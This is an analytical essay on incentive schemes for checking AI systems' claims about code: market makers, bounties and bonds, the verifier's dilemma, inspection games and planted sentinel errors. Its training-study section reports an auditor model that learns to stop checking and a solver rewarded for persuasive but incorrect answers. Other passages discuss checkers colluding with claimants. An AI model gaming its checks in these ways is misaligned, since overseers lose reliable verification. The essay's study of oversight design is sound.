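If an operator starts every market at 50% to be neutral, with b at $17.86 and a true error rate of 1%, anyone who knows the error rate can move the price to 99% without reading the code and expect to earn $11.38. Over the whole batch, the operator would expect to pay almost $114,000 for a fact it already knew. The blogger SimonM describes the same problem in *Prediction Markets aren't Magic*, using the example of a dating site that runs markets on whether pairs of users will match. The first bot to push every pairing down to 1% takes the subsidy.

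Small mistakes in the starting price cost much less. If the operator sets the starting price at a 2% chance of error when the true chance is 1%, a trader who corrects it earns an average of 5.6 cents per claim. A checker who gets there first receives this on top of the usual $1, so a wrong starting price by itself never lowers the reward for the first check. But someone faster could take the extra money without checking anything.

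The operator also uses the estimated error rate to choose b, and an estimate that is too high can stop checking altogether. Suppose the operator assumes an error rate of 1% and sets b at $17.86, but the AI system has improved and the true rate is 0.1%. Once someone has corrected the starting price, a perfect check earns only 14 cents. If the true rate is instead 5%, a check earns $3.54 and the operator overpays. Operators therefore need an independent estimate of the error rate before they open the market.

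### Fees, deposits and risk

On an LMSR without fees, a trader who moves the price to their own belief earns exactly the improvement in the expected score. The largest exchanges, such as Polymarket and its US rival Kalshi, instead use order books, which match offers from different traders. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) explains that accuracy and profit don't always go together there. In one example, the price is 50%, the true chance is 60% and a forecaster believes it is 90%. The forecaster is less accurate than the market but makes an average of 10 cents by buying one contract at 50 cents. On an LMSR, a forecaster who pushed the price to 90% would lose an average of 0.29b.

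Accurate forecasters can also lose money. Gu and colleagues cite a leaderboard that turns AI forecasts into trades, on which every agent lost money even though several were more accurate than the market. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices partly explain the losses, but Gu and colleagues show that a poor choice of bets can lose money even without these costs. They also derive betting strategies that turn better accuracy into an expected profit when the market is liquid enough.

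A small fee causes serious problems when prices are close to $1. Suppose the operator charges 1 cent per contract and the price starts at 99 cents. The fee cancels the 1 cent of profit on a correct claim, so nobody buys that contract. Checkers still bet against wrong claims, stopping a little earlier than before, but their average income falls from $1 to 80 cents per check. The price also becomes harder to interpret, because a claim that someone has checked and found correct stays at 99 cents, just like a claim that nobody has opened.

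Deposits have a similar effect. Hanson has traders set aside the most they could lose, so that they can cover their losses. To move the price of a correct claim from 99% to 99.9%, a checker pays $41.12 for contracts that later return $41.28, a profit of 16 cents. If the resolver takes a month to rule and the money could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, the checker loses 14 of those 16 cents in forgone interest. Doing this for all 9,900 correct claims at once would require about $407,000.

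Betting against a wrong claim uses capital much more efficiently. The checker can move the market's probability of error from 1% to 50% for $12.20 and make a profit of $69.86. Moving it from 50% to 99% takes another $69.86 and adds only $12.20 in profit. Checkers with little money can therefore collect most of the reward for an error. Slow settlement mainly discourages them from confirming that claims are correct.

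A checker who dislikes risk will want more than $1 on average for accepting a 37% chance of losing $82. Hanson mentions paying in lottery tickets as a theoretical remedy. Each ticket adds the same amount to the chance of winning a fixed prize, so someone who cares only about the prize has no reason to be cautious with tickets. A company that runs many AI checkers can more simply pool the risk. Over 10,000 independent checks, its income averages $10,000 with a standard deviation of about $816. Pooling gives less protection if errors come in clusters, because the company may then go through a long run of batches with almost no errors.

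### Paying for a second look

An LMSR pays for changes in the price, so once a perfect checker has moved the price to the truth, anyone who repeats the check earns nothing. The operator therefore doesn't pay ten people for one bug. It also means that two checkers who start on the same claim at the same time spend $2 between them to compete for an average reward of $1. Each would rather work on a claim the other isn't checking, but the price doesn't show who is working on what.

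When checks are imperfect, the reward for a second check depends on the result of the first. In the earlier example of an examination that catches 90% of errors, with b at $28.54, the price after an alarm is near 50%, and a perfect second check is worth an average of $19.75. After a clean result, it is worth 23 cents. Checkers will therefore sort real bugs from false alarms, but they will not recheck the claims that passed, which contain ten of the batch's 100 errors.

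SimonM argues that the market is an expensive way to buy information when many small pieces of evidence come from the same source. In his example, the market settles on a single toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and anyone may pay to toss the coin beforehand. After n tosses, the next one moves the price by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, and the profit from it shrinks like 1/n², so the number of tosses traders will pay for rises only with the square root of the subsidy.

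Suppose b is $200, a toss costs $1 and every bias is equally likely at the start. Traders will make about eight tosses, spending $8 and collecting about $30, including $11 for the first toss. An operator who could toss the coin, or hire someone to do it, would get far more tosses for the same money. The comparison is fairer when the operator doesn't know whom to hire. One commenter on the post suggests that markets are useful for reaching a consensus "in the presence of liars and idiots".

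Running separate markets on overlapping claims can also waste money. Suppose two claims rest on the same line of code and are always both correct or both wrong. One $1 check settles both, but two separate markets pay a total of $2 for it. Hanson's 2007 paper shows how a single LMSR can cover every combination of outcomes. With the same b, the operator's expected cost is never higher than with separate markets, because the entropy of the combination is never more than the sum of the separate entropies. In this example, the expected cost would be half. However, computing price updates for all the combinations can become impractical as the number of claims grows.

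### Other market makers at extreme prices

Many newer markets instead use a constant-product market maker, which holds a pool of x "correct" contracts and y "wrong" contracts. Every trade must leave x × y unchanged. A trader first buys pairs of contracts, one of each kind, which together are always worth $1. The pairs go into the pool, and the trader takes out contracts of the kind they want until the product is back at its old value. The price of a "correct" contract is y/(x + y).

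*Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) reports that the forecasting site Manifold uses a variant of this design and considers it easier for ordinary users to understand. Gnosis' *Automated Market Makers for Prediction Markets* offers software for both designs, which both require someone to fund the market maker before trading begins. Kliemann describes a new version of the LMSR for Zeitgeist, a blockchain prediction market, to replace a relative of the constant-product design that had suffered from arbitrage and ineffective liquidity.

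*pm-AMM* (Moallemi and Robinson, 2024) gives the value of the pool at any price P. It is proportional to the entropy for the LMSR and equal to 2L√(P(1 − P)) for the constant-product design, where L sets the size of the pool. A perfect checker can expect to take out this same value, so we can compare the two designs when each pays $1 per check on average.

| Error rate | LMSR: loss on a wrong claim | Constant product: loss on a wrong claim | LMSR: share of pay from correct claims | Constant product: share of pay from correct claims |
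|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.08 | $5 | 29% | 50% |
| 1% | $82 | $50 | 18% | 50% |
| 0.1% | $874 | $500 | 13% | 50% |

At a 1% error rate, the constant-product pool holds about half a "correct" contract and 50 "wrong" ones. A checker who confirms a claim gains up to 51 cents, and one who finds an error gains up to $50. Compared with the LMSR, the operator's worst-case loss is smaller and checkers' income is steadier.

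But the extra income from correct claims is hard to collect. To gain 45 of the 51 cents, a checker would have to put up about $450. With a fee of 1 cent per contract, nobody confirms correct claims, and the average income from a check falls to 49 cents, versus 80 cents for the LMSR. If the operator enlarges the pool or raises b to bring the average back to $1, the worst-case loss is a little over $100 in both designs. The constant-product formula therefore saves the operator money only where trading is almost free and settlement is quick.

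Chen and Pennock prove that if two market makers start at even odds and have the same worst-case loss, the one that absorbs more trading at some prices must absorb less at others. The LMSR absorbs more near 50%, while a market maker they derive from logarithmic utility, which is algebraically the same as the constant-product rule, absorbs more near 0% and 100%, where most AI claims would trade.

Moallemi and Robinson's pm-AMM reduces depth at extreme prices by offering fewer contracts when the price is near 0 or 1. They model a market on something like a basketball game, in which the score changes gradually and the price follows it. In this model, both standard designs lose the largest fraction of their remaining value at extreme prices, and the pm-AMM evens this out. That suits a sponsor who wants to spread losses evenly, but it would take money away from exactly the range in which checkers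 of AI claims need it. Moallemi and Robinson also warn that their model doesn't fit one-off surprises such as earthquakes, and discovering a bug is more like such a surprise than a gradual change in score.

The best shape for the subsidy depends on how evidence arrives. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) works it out for several cases. If evidence comes in many small, independent pieces, as it might when checkers run one test after another on the same code, the constant-product design pays out the same fraction of its remaining value at any price. By the same calculation, the LMSR pays out about half as large a fraction at 99% as at 50%, so it rewards weak evidence less when a claim is probably correct. The paper also shows how an operator can add or remove liquidity on a schedule to control when the losses occur.

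Liquidity-sensitive market makers adjust to trading volume. In the best-known version, due to Abraham Othman and colleagues, the liquidity parameter b grows with the number of contracts traders hold, so prices move quickly when a market is new and more slowly once it is busy. The operator also charges a small margin that can cover some of the losses. This works well when the operator cannot predict which markets will be popular. With AI claims, however, the first check needs the largest reward but gets the smallest, and most claims will never attract a second trader. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a b that falls as evidence accumulates.

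### Who earns money in practice

The best evidence on who collects the subsidy comes from Almanis, a forecasting site that ran LMSR markets on politics, economics and other topics from December 2015 to May 2017. Its 2,770 users each started with 1,000 points, and b was set to 150 in its markets. The site paid about $105,000 in prizes to users for improving their balances. In *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022) looked for the traders who moved the site's prices towards the truth.

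Bossaerts and colleagues couldn't observe what traders knew, so they relied on a pattern in the trades. On an LMSR, a trader who stops buying at 70% has revealed a belief of roughly 70%. If other people then push the price to 80%, that trader should sell and bring it back down if they are acting on real information. The researchers called traders "price-sensitive" if they consistently did this. In the 152 markets analysed, an average of about 7% of traders, or three per market, were price-sensitive. The method needs at least three trades from each person, and among those who traded that often, the typical share was a third.

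Traders can meet this definition and still be wrong, so Bossaerts and colleagues tested whether each trade made prices better at ranking events that happened above events that did not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, trades by the price-sensitive group raised the score by 0.02 to 0.04, depending on how long the market had left to run. Trades by everyone else left the score about the same or slightly lower, and their larger trades lowered it the most. Forecasts were also more accurate in markets with at least two price-sensitive traders than in those with one or none.

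In the published version, *Price formation in field prediction markets* (2024), Bossaerts and colleagues report that the traders they identified as informed earned more on average than a theoretical minimum for someone with information, while the others did not. An LMSR can therefore direct money to a small group of useful participants without the operator first identifying them.

This evidence comes from people who traded repeatedly on uncertain events, and single checks of AI claims would look different. If one checker reads the code and moves the price straight to the truth, they will have no reason to trade again, and this method will not recognise them as informed. Bossaerts and colleagues had this problem in four sets of markets on whether scientific experiments would replicate, where prices were often so accurate that informed traders had little to correct. Those traders also had small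 budgets relative to b, so their trades moved the price only part of the way to what they believed.

Skill on Almanis did not carry over reliably from one topic to another. The person who met the definition most often did so in 64 markets but not in 42 others. In the replication markets, where all the questions fell within the participants' field, informed trading in one market better predicted informed trading in the others. An operator might likewise find that a checker with a good record on one kind of code remains useful only for that kind.

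Small informed groups also earn much of the money on exchanges without a sponsor. The Jerusalem Post reports a study of Polymarket by Gómez-Cram and colleagues in which fewer than 3.5% of 1.72 million accounts took more than 30% of the profits. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) traces part of the money on Kalshi to people who bet too heavily on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". These bettors' losses help cover what market makers lose to informed traders.

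The LMSR seems to have its clearest advantage when few people trade. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov et al., 2024) compared LMSR markets with continuous double auctions, in which traders can deal only with one another. The LMSR markets produced more accurate forecasts, especially on questions with little trading.

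## Bounties and bonds for challengers

Unlike a market maker, a challenge scheme pays only for errors, so a challenger faces two decisions. Before examining a claim, they must decide whether the examination is worth $1. If they have doubts after examining it, they must decide whether to risk a bond on a challenge. It is easier to start with the second decision.

### Deciding whether to dispute

Suppose a challenger has examined a claim and believes it is wrong with probability q. Disputing it costs a fee F. If the resolver rules the claim wrong, the challenger recovers their bond S and receives the bounty B. Otherwise, they lose the bond. On average, the dispute earns

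qB − (1 − q)S − F,

which is positive only if

q > (S + F)/(B + S).

On Polymarket's terms, with a bounty of $375, a bond of $750 and no fee, a disputer needs to be more than 67% sure of winning to expect a profit. If the bond equals the bounty, the threshold falls to 50%. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* derives the same formula, with the cost of inspection in place of the fee.

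This threshold matters only to a challenger who is unsure of the truth. In the earlier example of an examination that catches 90% of errors, the chance of an error when the examination flags one is only about 48%. If the bond equals the bounty, the challenger should therefore not dispute the output. Since no result of the examination would then lead to a dispute, paying for it is pointless, however large the bounty.

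The operator could ask for a smaller bond, such as $50, in which case a bounty of about $166 would cover the cost of this examination. Alternatively, the challenger could examine the claim again after each alarm, which adds less than 2 cents to the average cost per claim. If the two examinations' mistakes are independent, two alarms raise the chance that the claim is wrong to almost 99%, and a bounty and bond of about $127 each are enough.

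The bond doesn't have to be large to keep out people who dispute claims unread. A perfect checker who looks first earns an average of ε(B − F) − c per claim. Someone who disputes every claim unread earns εB − (1 − ε)S − F. Looking first is better whenever

S + F > c/(1 − ε),

which is $1.01 in the running example. A bond of a few dollars would therefore do the job. A larger bond might help to pay for the resolver's time, but it also silences challengers who are fairly sure and can't be certain.

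### Deciding whether to look

Leaving aside the dispute fee, a perfect checker expects to earn εB from examining a claim, so looking pays only if

εB ≥ c, or B ≥ c/ε.

The bounty must be at least $100 at a 1% error rate and $1,000 at 0.1%. Any dispute fee is added to these amounts. Over the batch of 10,000 claims, at a 1% error rate, the operator pays 100 bounties of $100, or $10,000, the same as with the LMSR.

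Checkers face slightly more risk than with the LMSR. Someone who examines 100 claims has the same 37% chance of finding no errors, but in that case loses $100 instead of $82. However, checkers don't have to tie up money to confirm correct claims, so slow settlement does less harm.

Shi and Joo use the same condition in *Operator*, where the bounty comes from the claimant's bond. They conclude that correctness is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. But if every claim is correct, the chance of finding an error is zero and no finite bond satisfies the condition. Shi and Joo also expect better AI to strengthen the scheme, partly because it will make errors cheaper to find. Cheaper checking will help, but better AI should also make errors rarer. If the cost of a check and the error rate both fall tenfold, the required bounty stays the same.

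A scheme can do much worse if nobody finds it worthwhile to check claims. In simulations for *Bonded Recourse*, uncompensated losses were about five times higher when people inflated their damage claims and there was no challenger than when everyone cooperated. The protocol does not subsidise challengers, and *Bonded Recourse* acknowledges that low-value or niche claims will remain exposed until somebody pays people to watch them.

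### The verifier's dilemma

So far the error rate has been fixed, but claimants may decide how careful to be based on how closely they expect to be checked. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) studies this problem on blockchains, where someone who posts a false result may be able to steal money unless a checker objects. If checkers examine every result, posting a false one is unprofitable. But checkers who are paid only for catching false results then earn nothing, so they do better to stop checking, which makes posting false results profitable again.

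Mamageishvili and Felten trace the name "verifier's dilemma" to a 2015 paper on blockchain incentives by Loi Luu and colleagues. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, state it as a theorem. They consider a game with one claimant and one or more checkers, under three conditions:

- An honest check costs something.
- Honest work always passes an honest check.
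- Checkers report only "success" or "fail".

Under these conditions, no payment rule can create a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which the claimant and the checkers are all honest. "Pure-strategy" means that nobody chooses at random.

Suppose the claimant is always honest. Every honest check then ends in a report of "success". A checker who sends that report without looking receives the same payment and saves the effort of checking. The operator can't fix this by comparing checkers' reports or by fining checkers who miss errors, because there are no errors to find.

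The theorem still allows equilibria in which people act at random, and it doesn't cover schemes in which checkers report more than a verdict. Zhao and colleagues use such a scheme, adding hidden flags, similar to planted errors, for checkers to find.

A larger bounty only postpones the problem. Suppose a checker receives v for passing a claim and B for finding an error. Zhao and colleagues prove a result that, in these terms, makes it best not to look whenever

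ε < c/(B − v).

If the bounty is $100 and passing a claim pays nothing, checkers stop checking once the error rate drops below 1%. *Looking for Attention* (2025), which designs random tests for blockchain checkers, also observes that the dilemma persists even when proven fraud carries heavy penalties.

In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, checkers also lose a deposit if a false result gets through. This penalty could replace part of the bounty. If checkers lost $50 for each error they missed, a $50 bounty would make checking as good as not checking. But they would lose an average of 50 cents per claim either way, so they would need a flat fee of 50 cents to keep taking part. The total cost to the operator is still $1 per claim. The penalty also works only if the operator finds out about missed errors. On a blockchain, a theft soon becomes obvious, but a bug that every checker missed could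 stay hidden for years.

### Several challengers and one prize

Open challenge schemes let many checkers examine the same claim. Suppose there are n of them, each looks with probability a, and those who find an error share the bounty equally. (Giving the whole bounty to one of them at random would produce the same average income.) The chance that at least one of them looks is

D = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

As a group, they receive an average of εBD per claim and spend nac on checking. If each of them is willing to choose at random, looking and not looking must be equally profitable, so the group breaks even:

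εBD = nac.

Suppose the bounty is $100, just enough to keep one checker at work. The group then receives D dollars per claim and spends na dollars. With two or more checkers, D is smaller than na whenever anyone looks, because the checkers sometimes examine the same claim, so the only solution is that nobody looks. One checker could break even by looking while the others stayed away, but they would need a way to agree on who that should be.

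A bounty of $200 gets people to look, although coverage declines as more checkers join.

| Checkers | Chance that each one looks | Errors found, out of 100 | Spent on checking the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | $10,000 |
| 2 | 100% | 100 | $20,000 |
| 3 | 63% | 95 | $19,000 |
| 5 | 36% | 89 | $17,800 |
| 10 | 17% | 84 | $16,800 |
| Very many | close to 0% | 80 | $15,900 |

In every row, the operator pays $200 for each error found. A single checker keeps half of this as profit. Multiple checkers spend all of it on checks, many of them duplicates. The operator would have to raise the bounty to about $465 for a very large crowd to find 99 of the 100 errors.

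The operator could avoid most of this waste by reserving each claim for one checker for a limited time. A bounty slightly above $100 would then be enough. But an error may pass if the assigned checker is careless or secretly working with the claimant.

### One winner or many

Challenge protocols such as Arbitrum's *BoLD* allow only one winning challenger. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask whether this can work when a minority of challengers are secret allies of a dishonest claimant. Their two goals are that every honest challenger at least breaks even on average, and that the claimant and its allies together lose at least a set share of the claimant's bond, even if an ally wins the bounty.

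With a single winner, the result depends on who controls the order of the challenges:

- If the claimant sells priority, an ally can outbid everyone else because the money goes back to the claimant. Honest challengers never win, and they lose whatever they spent on checking.
- If an outsider sells priority, challengers bid up to almost the full value of winning. They have already paid for their checks, so that cost doesn't restrain their bids, and the winner has almost nothing left to cover it.
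- If the order is random, each of N challengers wins one time in N. The bounty has to cover N checks plus the cost of pursuing one dispute, so it grows with the number of challengers.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose paying an equal share to everyone who submits a valid challenge. Being first is then worth almost nothing, and nobody can profit by selling priority. This can achieve both goals if the claimant's bond is large enough and, when the claimant has many allies, the operator destroys part of the bond so that they can't win it all back.

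Having many winners is expensive. Suppose 20 challengers each spend $1 on checking and $4 on pursuing a dispute, and eight of them are allies of the claimant. The allies recover 40% of whatever the operator pays out. For the claimant and its allies to lose at least 70% of the bond, the operator can pay out at most 75% of it. If random order determines a single winner, the bounty must be at least $24 and the bond at least $32. If all 20 win, the bounties must total at least $100 and the bond must be at least about $133, because every challenger has to pursue the dispute.

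Lee and colleagues say that, if allies make up a large enough share of the challengers, the required bond depends on the number of allies and not on the total number of challengers. But the operator can't pay out more than the bond, so the bond must always be at least as large as the challengers' combined costs. In the cases they describe, the number of allies has to grow with the total number of challengers, and the required bond grows too.

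These payoffs also assume that an error has already occurred. If only 1% of claims are wrong, each challenger makes an average of 100 checks for every dispute. Each of the 20 winners would then need $104, bringing the total to $2,080 for an error that one checker could have found for $104.

Requiring that every honest challenger break even is also stricter than necessary, since a single one can catch the error. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that a weaker goal would make safety depend on who takes part. That concern is reasonable when one false result could drain a blockchain's funds. For thousands of small claims about code, an operator would probably do better to pay one or two checkers per claim.

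### When claimants choose how careful to be

Economists use the inspection game to study how often people break rules when someone might inspect them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to two AI models. The solver, or claimant, produces answers, and the auditor, or checker, decides whether to send an answer for closer examination.

The solver receives r_A unless an audit finds its answer wrong, in which case it receives a lower amount, r_M. It also gains Ω from giving a wrong answer, whether or not the auditor catches it. For a software company, Ω could be the money saved by skipping tests. For a language model, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of training that rewards persuasive but incorrect answers. They use "incentive" to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, so a model can have an incentive without thinking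 about rewards.

If the auditor examines a share p of answers, a careful solver earns r_A and a careless one earns an average of

r_A + Ω − p(r_A − r_M).

These are equal when

p = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

The auditor receives r_catch for catching a wrong answer, pays r_audit for every audit, and loses a further r_fp if the answer turns out to be correct. If a share e of answers is wrong, an audit earns an average of

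e × r_catch − (1 − e) × r_fp − r_audit,

which is zero when

e = (r_audit + r_fp)/(r_catch + r_fp).

This has the same form as the dispute threshold, (S + F)/(B + S), because the auditor is like a challenger who disputes an answer before knowing whether it is wrong.

The game has no pure-strategy equilibrium if catching an error pays more than a check costs, checking a correct claim costs something, and the claimant's penalty exceeds Ω. In its only equilibrium, claimants are wrong at rate e and checkers check at rate p. In the example below, carelessness saves the claimant $2 per claim, and a check costs $1 whether or not the claim is correct. The operator pays the bounty, and the penalty is what a claimant loses when a checker catches an error.

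| Penalty | Bounty | Share of claims checked | Wrong claims, out of 10,000 | Wrong claims that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100 | 20% | 100 | 80 |
| $100 | $100 | 2% | 100 | 98 |
| $10 | $1,000 | 20% | 10 | 8 |
| $100 | $1,000 | 2% | 10 | 9.8 |

A tenfold increase in the penalty reduces checking by 90% and has no effect on the number of wrong claims. With a harsher penalty, a smaller chance of a check is enough to discourage carelessness. If checkers kept checking 20% of claims, claimants would become more careful, the error rate would drop below 1%, and checking would stop paying. Checkers therefore cut back until claimants are again willing to be careless 1% of the time, and more of the errors go unnoticed.

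A tenfold increase in the bounty reduces wrong claims by 90%. The operator's total bill stays the same because checkers collect the bounty a tenth as often. With a $10 penalty, the operator pays $2,000 in total with either a $100 bounty and 20 errors or a $1,000 bounty and two errors.

Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier work on inspection games calls the effect of harsher penalties the "paradox of penalties". The paradox depends on the claimant's penalty being separate from the checker's pay. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, the checker receives the claimant's forfeited deposit, so raising the deposit also raises the bounty. A larger deposit still reduces checking, but it also makes wrong claims rarer. An operator who wants penalties to reduce errors should therefore pay checkers at least part of the penalty.

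People don't follow the formula exactly. In laboratory experiments cited by Agarwal and colleagues, harsher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to it more than the theory predicts. AI models in training may never settle at the equilibrium either. When errors are common, the auditor learns to check, and the solver learns to be careful. The auditor then finds fewer errors and checks less, so the solver can become careless again.

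Adding checkers doesn't improve detection in Mamageishvili and Felten's model. A claimant cares only about the chance that somebody will check the claim, and in equilibrium this depends on what the claimant stands to gain and lose. In their example, a claimant could steal $1 billion with a false claim but would risk a $1 million deposit. A single checker examines 99.9% of claims. With 12 checkers, each examines about 44%, and the chance that at least one checks a given claim is still 99.9%.

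Because the 12 checkers expect to share the prize, errors must be more common for checking to be profitable. False claims become several times as frequent as with one checker, and more of them go undetected. Mamageishvili and Felten recommend having as few checkers as possible, with some spares in case one goes offline. Outsiders may not help either, because when one checker has a deposit at stake and one outsider does not, the outsider never checks.

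### Training a claimant and a checker together

Fixed rewards may lead the auditor to stop checking, so Agarwal and colleagues tried changing the rewards during training. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model for programming, as the solver and the auditor. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor either wrote a one-line test that should fail if the program had a bug, or declined to object. The researchers then ran the program against the problem's own tests to find out which was right.

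Training had 80 rounds. In each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, and the solver trained on that set, followed by the auditor. The controller favoured the sets that had recently produced the best results on a separate scale, which gave 1 point for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for an error the auditor caught, and 0.1 if the solver declined to answer. The scale deducted 0.3 for a false alarm and 1 for an uncaught error.

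Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with training only the solver, training both models with simple rewards of 0 or 1, and keeping the controller's default rewards throughout. Before training, 61.9% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were wrong programs. Adaptive rewards reduced this to 28.6%, while the other methods ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. The result with adaptive rewards was 52% lower than with the default rewards, the best alternative. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, 56.75% of responses were wrong programs with adaptive rewards, compared with 84% with the simple rewards, a reduction of 32%.

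The improvement came largely from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with adaptive rewards solved fewer problems than the one trained with simple rewards, and it scored worse on the researchers' own scale than the untrained model did. Still, it was good at choosing when to decline. When forced to attempt every problem, it failed 99% of those it would have declined, compared with 85% of all problems. In another experiment, a solver trained alone with a small reward for declining gave wrong programs in only 1% of its responses, but it was almost useless because it declined 97.5% of the time.

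It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from adapting the rewards. Some of the eight reward sets rewarded the solver more for declining than any of the main alternatives did, and Agarwal and colleagues don't report a run that used one of those sets throughout. They also trained each method only once.

In the run with default rewards, the auditor was declining to object 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues explain this as the predicted failure, in which the solver improves and there is less reason to check it. But errors were still common at the end of training, when almost 60% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were wrong. The default rewards gave the auditor 1 point for catching an error but deducted 1 point for most false alarms and 2 for an invalid test. An auditor that often wrote bad tests could have learned not to object, just as a large bond can deter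 a challenger.

### Honest mistakes

One objection to the inspection game is that it treats errors as choices. An AI system may do its best and still misread a specification, and a penalty can't deter a mistake the claimant doesn't know it is making.

Honest mistakes make the operator's problem easier in one way. If 1% of claims are wrong however careful the claimant is, there will always be errors to find, and a large enough bounty can keep checkers working permanently. The theorem by Zhao and colleagues does not rule this out, because it concerns claimants whose work always passes an honest check. Agarwal and colleagues extend their model to solvers that sometimes make mistakes and judges that sometimes give wrong verdicts. If the penalty for errors and the reward for catching them are both large enough, the solver always tries to be correct and the auditor always checks. With a perfect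 judge and no cost for false alarms, the reward is large enough when εB > c, where ε is the error rate, B is the bounty and c is the cost of a check. If a check costs $1 and the error rate is 1%, a bounty of just over $100 is enough.

Most claimants probably make both avoidable and unavoidable errors. Suppose 1% of claims are unavoidably wrong. If the bounty is $50, checking pays only once the error rate reaches 2%, so claimants can add another 1% through carelessness before anyone has a reason to check. If the bounty is $200, checking already pays at 1%. A single checker would then examine every claim, and carelessness wouldn't pay as long as the penalty exceeded what the claimant saved.

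With the $200 bounty, the checker looks at every claim whatever the penalty, so harsher penalties don't reduce checking and the paradox of penalties disappears. Mamageishvili and Felten's result that extra checkers leave total detection unchanged also fails, because it relies on claimants becoming more careless when checkers are added. If claimants can't adjust, extra checkers who share one prize find fewer errors, as in the calculation with the $200 bounty. The thresholds for looking and disputing still apply, because they depend on how likely a claim is to be wrong, not on why it is wrong.

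Penalties can still reduce honest mistakes indirectly. A company that pays for each error has a reason to test its AI system more thoroughly, and a model that can detect its own uncertainty can decline to make a claim, as the solver learned to do. If the model can't detect it, the penalty just adds to the claimant's costs. A claimant with a 1% error rate and a $500 bond would lose an average of $5 per claim if checkers caught every error, and would have to charge users $5 more per claim. A $100 bond would cost it only $1 per claim and, if the checker received all of it, would be just enough to pay for the checking.

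## Planted errors and random audits

A bounty has to grow as errors become rarer, but the operator pays it only when a checker finds one. Many employers instead pay people for correct answers. A company might ask its staff to correct any mistakes in an AI system's draft answers, then pay them for each final answer that is right. Bastani and Cachon (2025) found that this arrangement becomes more expensive as the AI system improves, because staff can earn almost as much by submitting the drafts unread. They call this the human–AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version, which they call incentive collapse.

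### Why pay for correct answers collapses

Suppose the operator pays a checker R dollars for every final answer that is correct. A perfect checker who examines all 10,000 claims and corrects the 100 errors earns R on every claim, while one who passes everything on unread still earns R on 9,900 of them. Checking therefore adds 1% of R per claim on average, so R must be at least $100 to cover the $1 cost of checking each claim. The batch then costs $1 million, of which $990,000 pays for claims that were correct from the start. The operator can't avoid this, because a correct answer looks the same whether or not anyone checked it.

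A bounty depends on whether the checker overturned the AI system's answer. A $100 bounty gives checkers the same reason to look but costs only $10,000 for the batch, or $1 per claim.

Verifying only a random sample of the final answers doesn't reduce the total payment. If the operator verifies 5% of them and pays only for those, each payment has to rise from $100 to $2,000. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct answer, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. They also show that expected pay must grow without limit as ε falls, although perhaps much more slowly, under any rule where more correct answers never reduce pay. Such rules include bonuses for high overall accuracy and pay for agreeing with other workers. For a risk-neutral worker, the minimum is proportional to ln(1/ε), which rises by half when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

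The theorems assume that pay is never negative, which rules out fines. With fines, the operator could pay the checker only $1 per claim and charge $100 for every wrong final answer. The checker would then do as well by looking as by not looking.

The proof of the general result also requires a single pay rule to work at every possible error rate. An operator who knows the error rate can do better. Suppose it pays $158 for a block of 100 claims only if all the final answers are correct. An unread block is entirely correct 37% of the time, so a checker who reads nothing earns an average of $58. A checker who reads everything earns $158 and spends $100, which also leaves $58. A slightly larger payment, still about $1.58 per claim, makes reading everything the better choice. At an error rate of 0.1%, blocks of 1,000 claims also cost about $1.58 per claim.

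Fines and block payments both require the operator to know which final answers are correct, and finding out means redoing the checkers' work. For most operators, this is probably a bigger obstacle than the theorems.

### Paying for errors the operator planted

Yin and colleagues propose that the operator plant some errors, using what they call "sentinel tasks". With probability ρ, the operator shows the worker a task whose answer it already knows, along with a deliberately wrong AI output. A worker who corrects the error receives a bonus w.

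Let e now stand for the worker's effort, from 0 to 1. Effort costs the worker c(e) and catches an error with probability q(e), and μ(w) is how much the worker values the bonus. The worker can't tell which tasks are planted, so they choose the effort that maximises ρ·μ(w)·q(e) − c(e). At the best level of effort,

ρ·μ(w)·q′(e) = c′(e).

The left side is how much a little more effort adds to the expected bonus, and the right side is how much that effort burdens the worker. The AI system's error rate doesn't appear on either side, so the worker's incentive to make an effort stays the same as the AI system improves.

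Suppose the operator plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays $10 for each one corrected. Effort e catches an error with probability e and costs the worker e²/2 dollars, and the worker values money at face value. The condition becomes e = ρw = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the worker catches half of all errors, planted or real. The expected bonus is 0.05 × $10 × 0.5 = $0.25 per task, and the effort costs the worker $0.125. A $20 bonus would raise effort to 1 and the expected bonus to $1 per task.

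In the running example, a check costs $1 and finds every error. The operator plants 526 errors among the 10,000 real claims, so they make up 5% of what checkers see, and pays $20 for each planted error found. The table compares this with the other ways of paying, leaving out the cost of making the planted errors.

| What the operator pays for | Payment at 1% errors | Cost of the batch | Payment at 0.1% errors | Cost of the batch |
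|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct final answer | $100 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Each real error found | $100 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Each planted error found | $20 | $10,520 | $20 | $10,520 |
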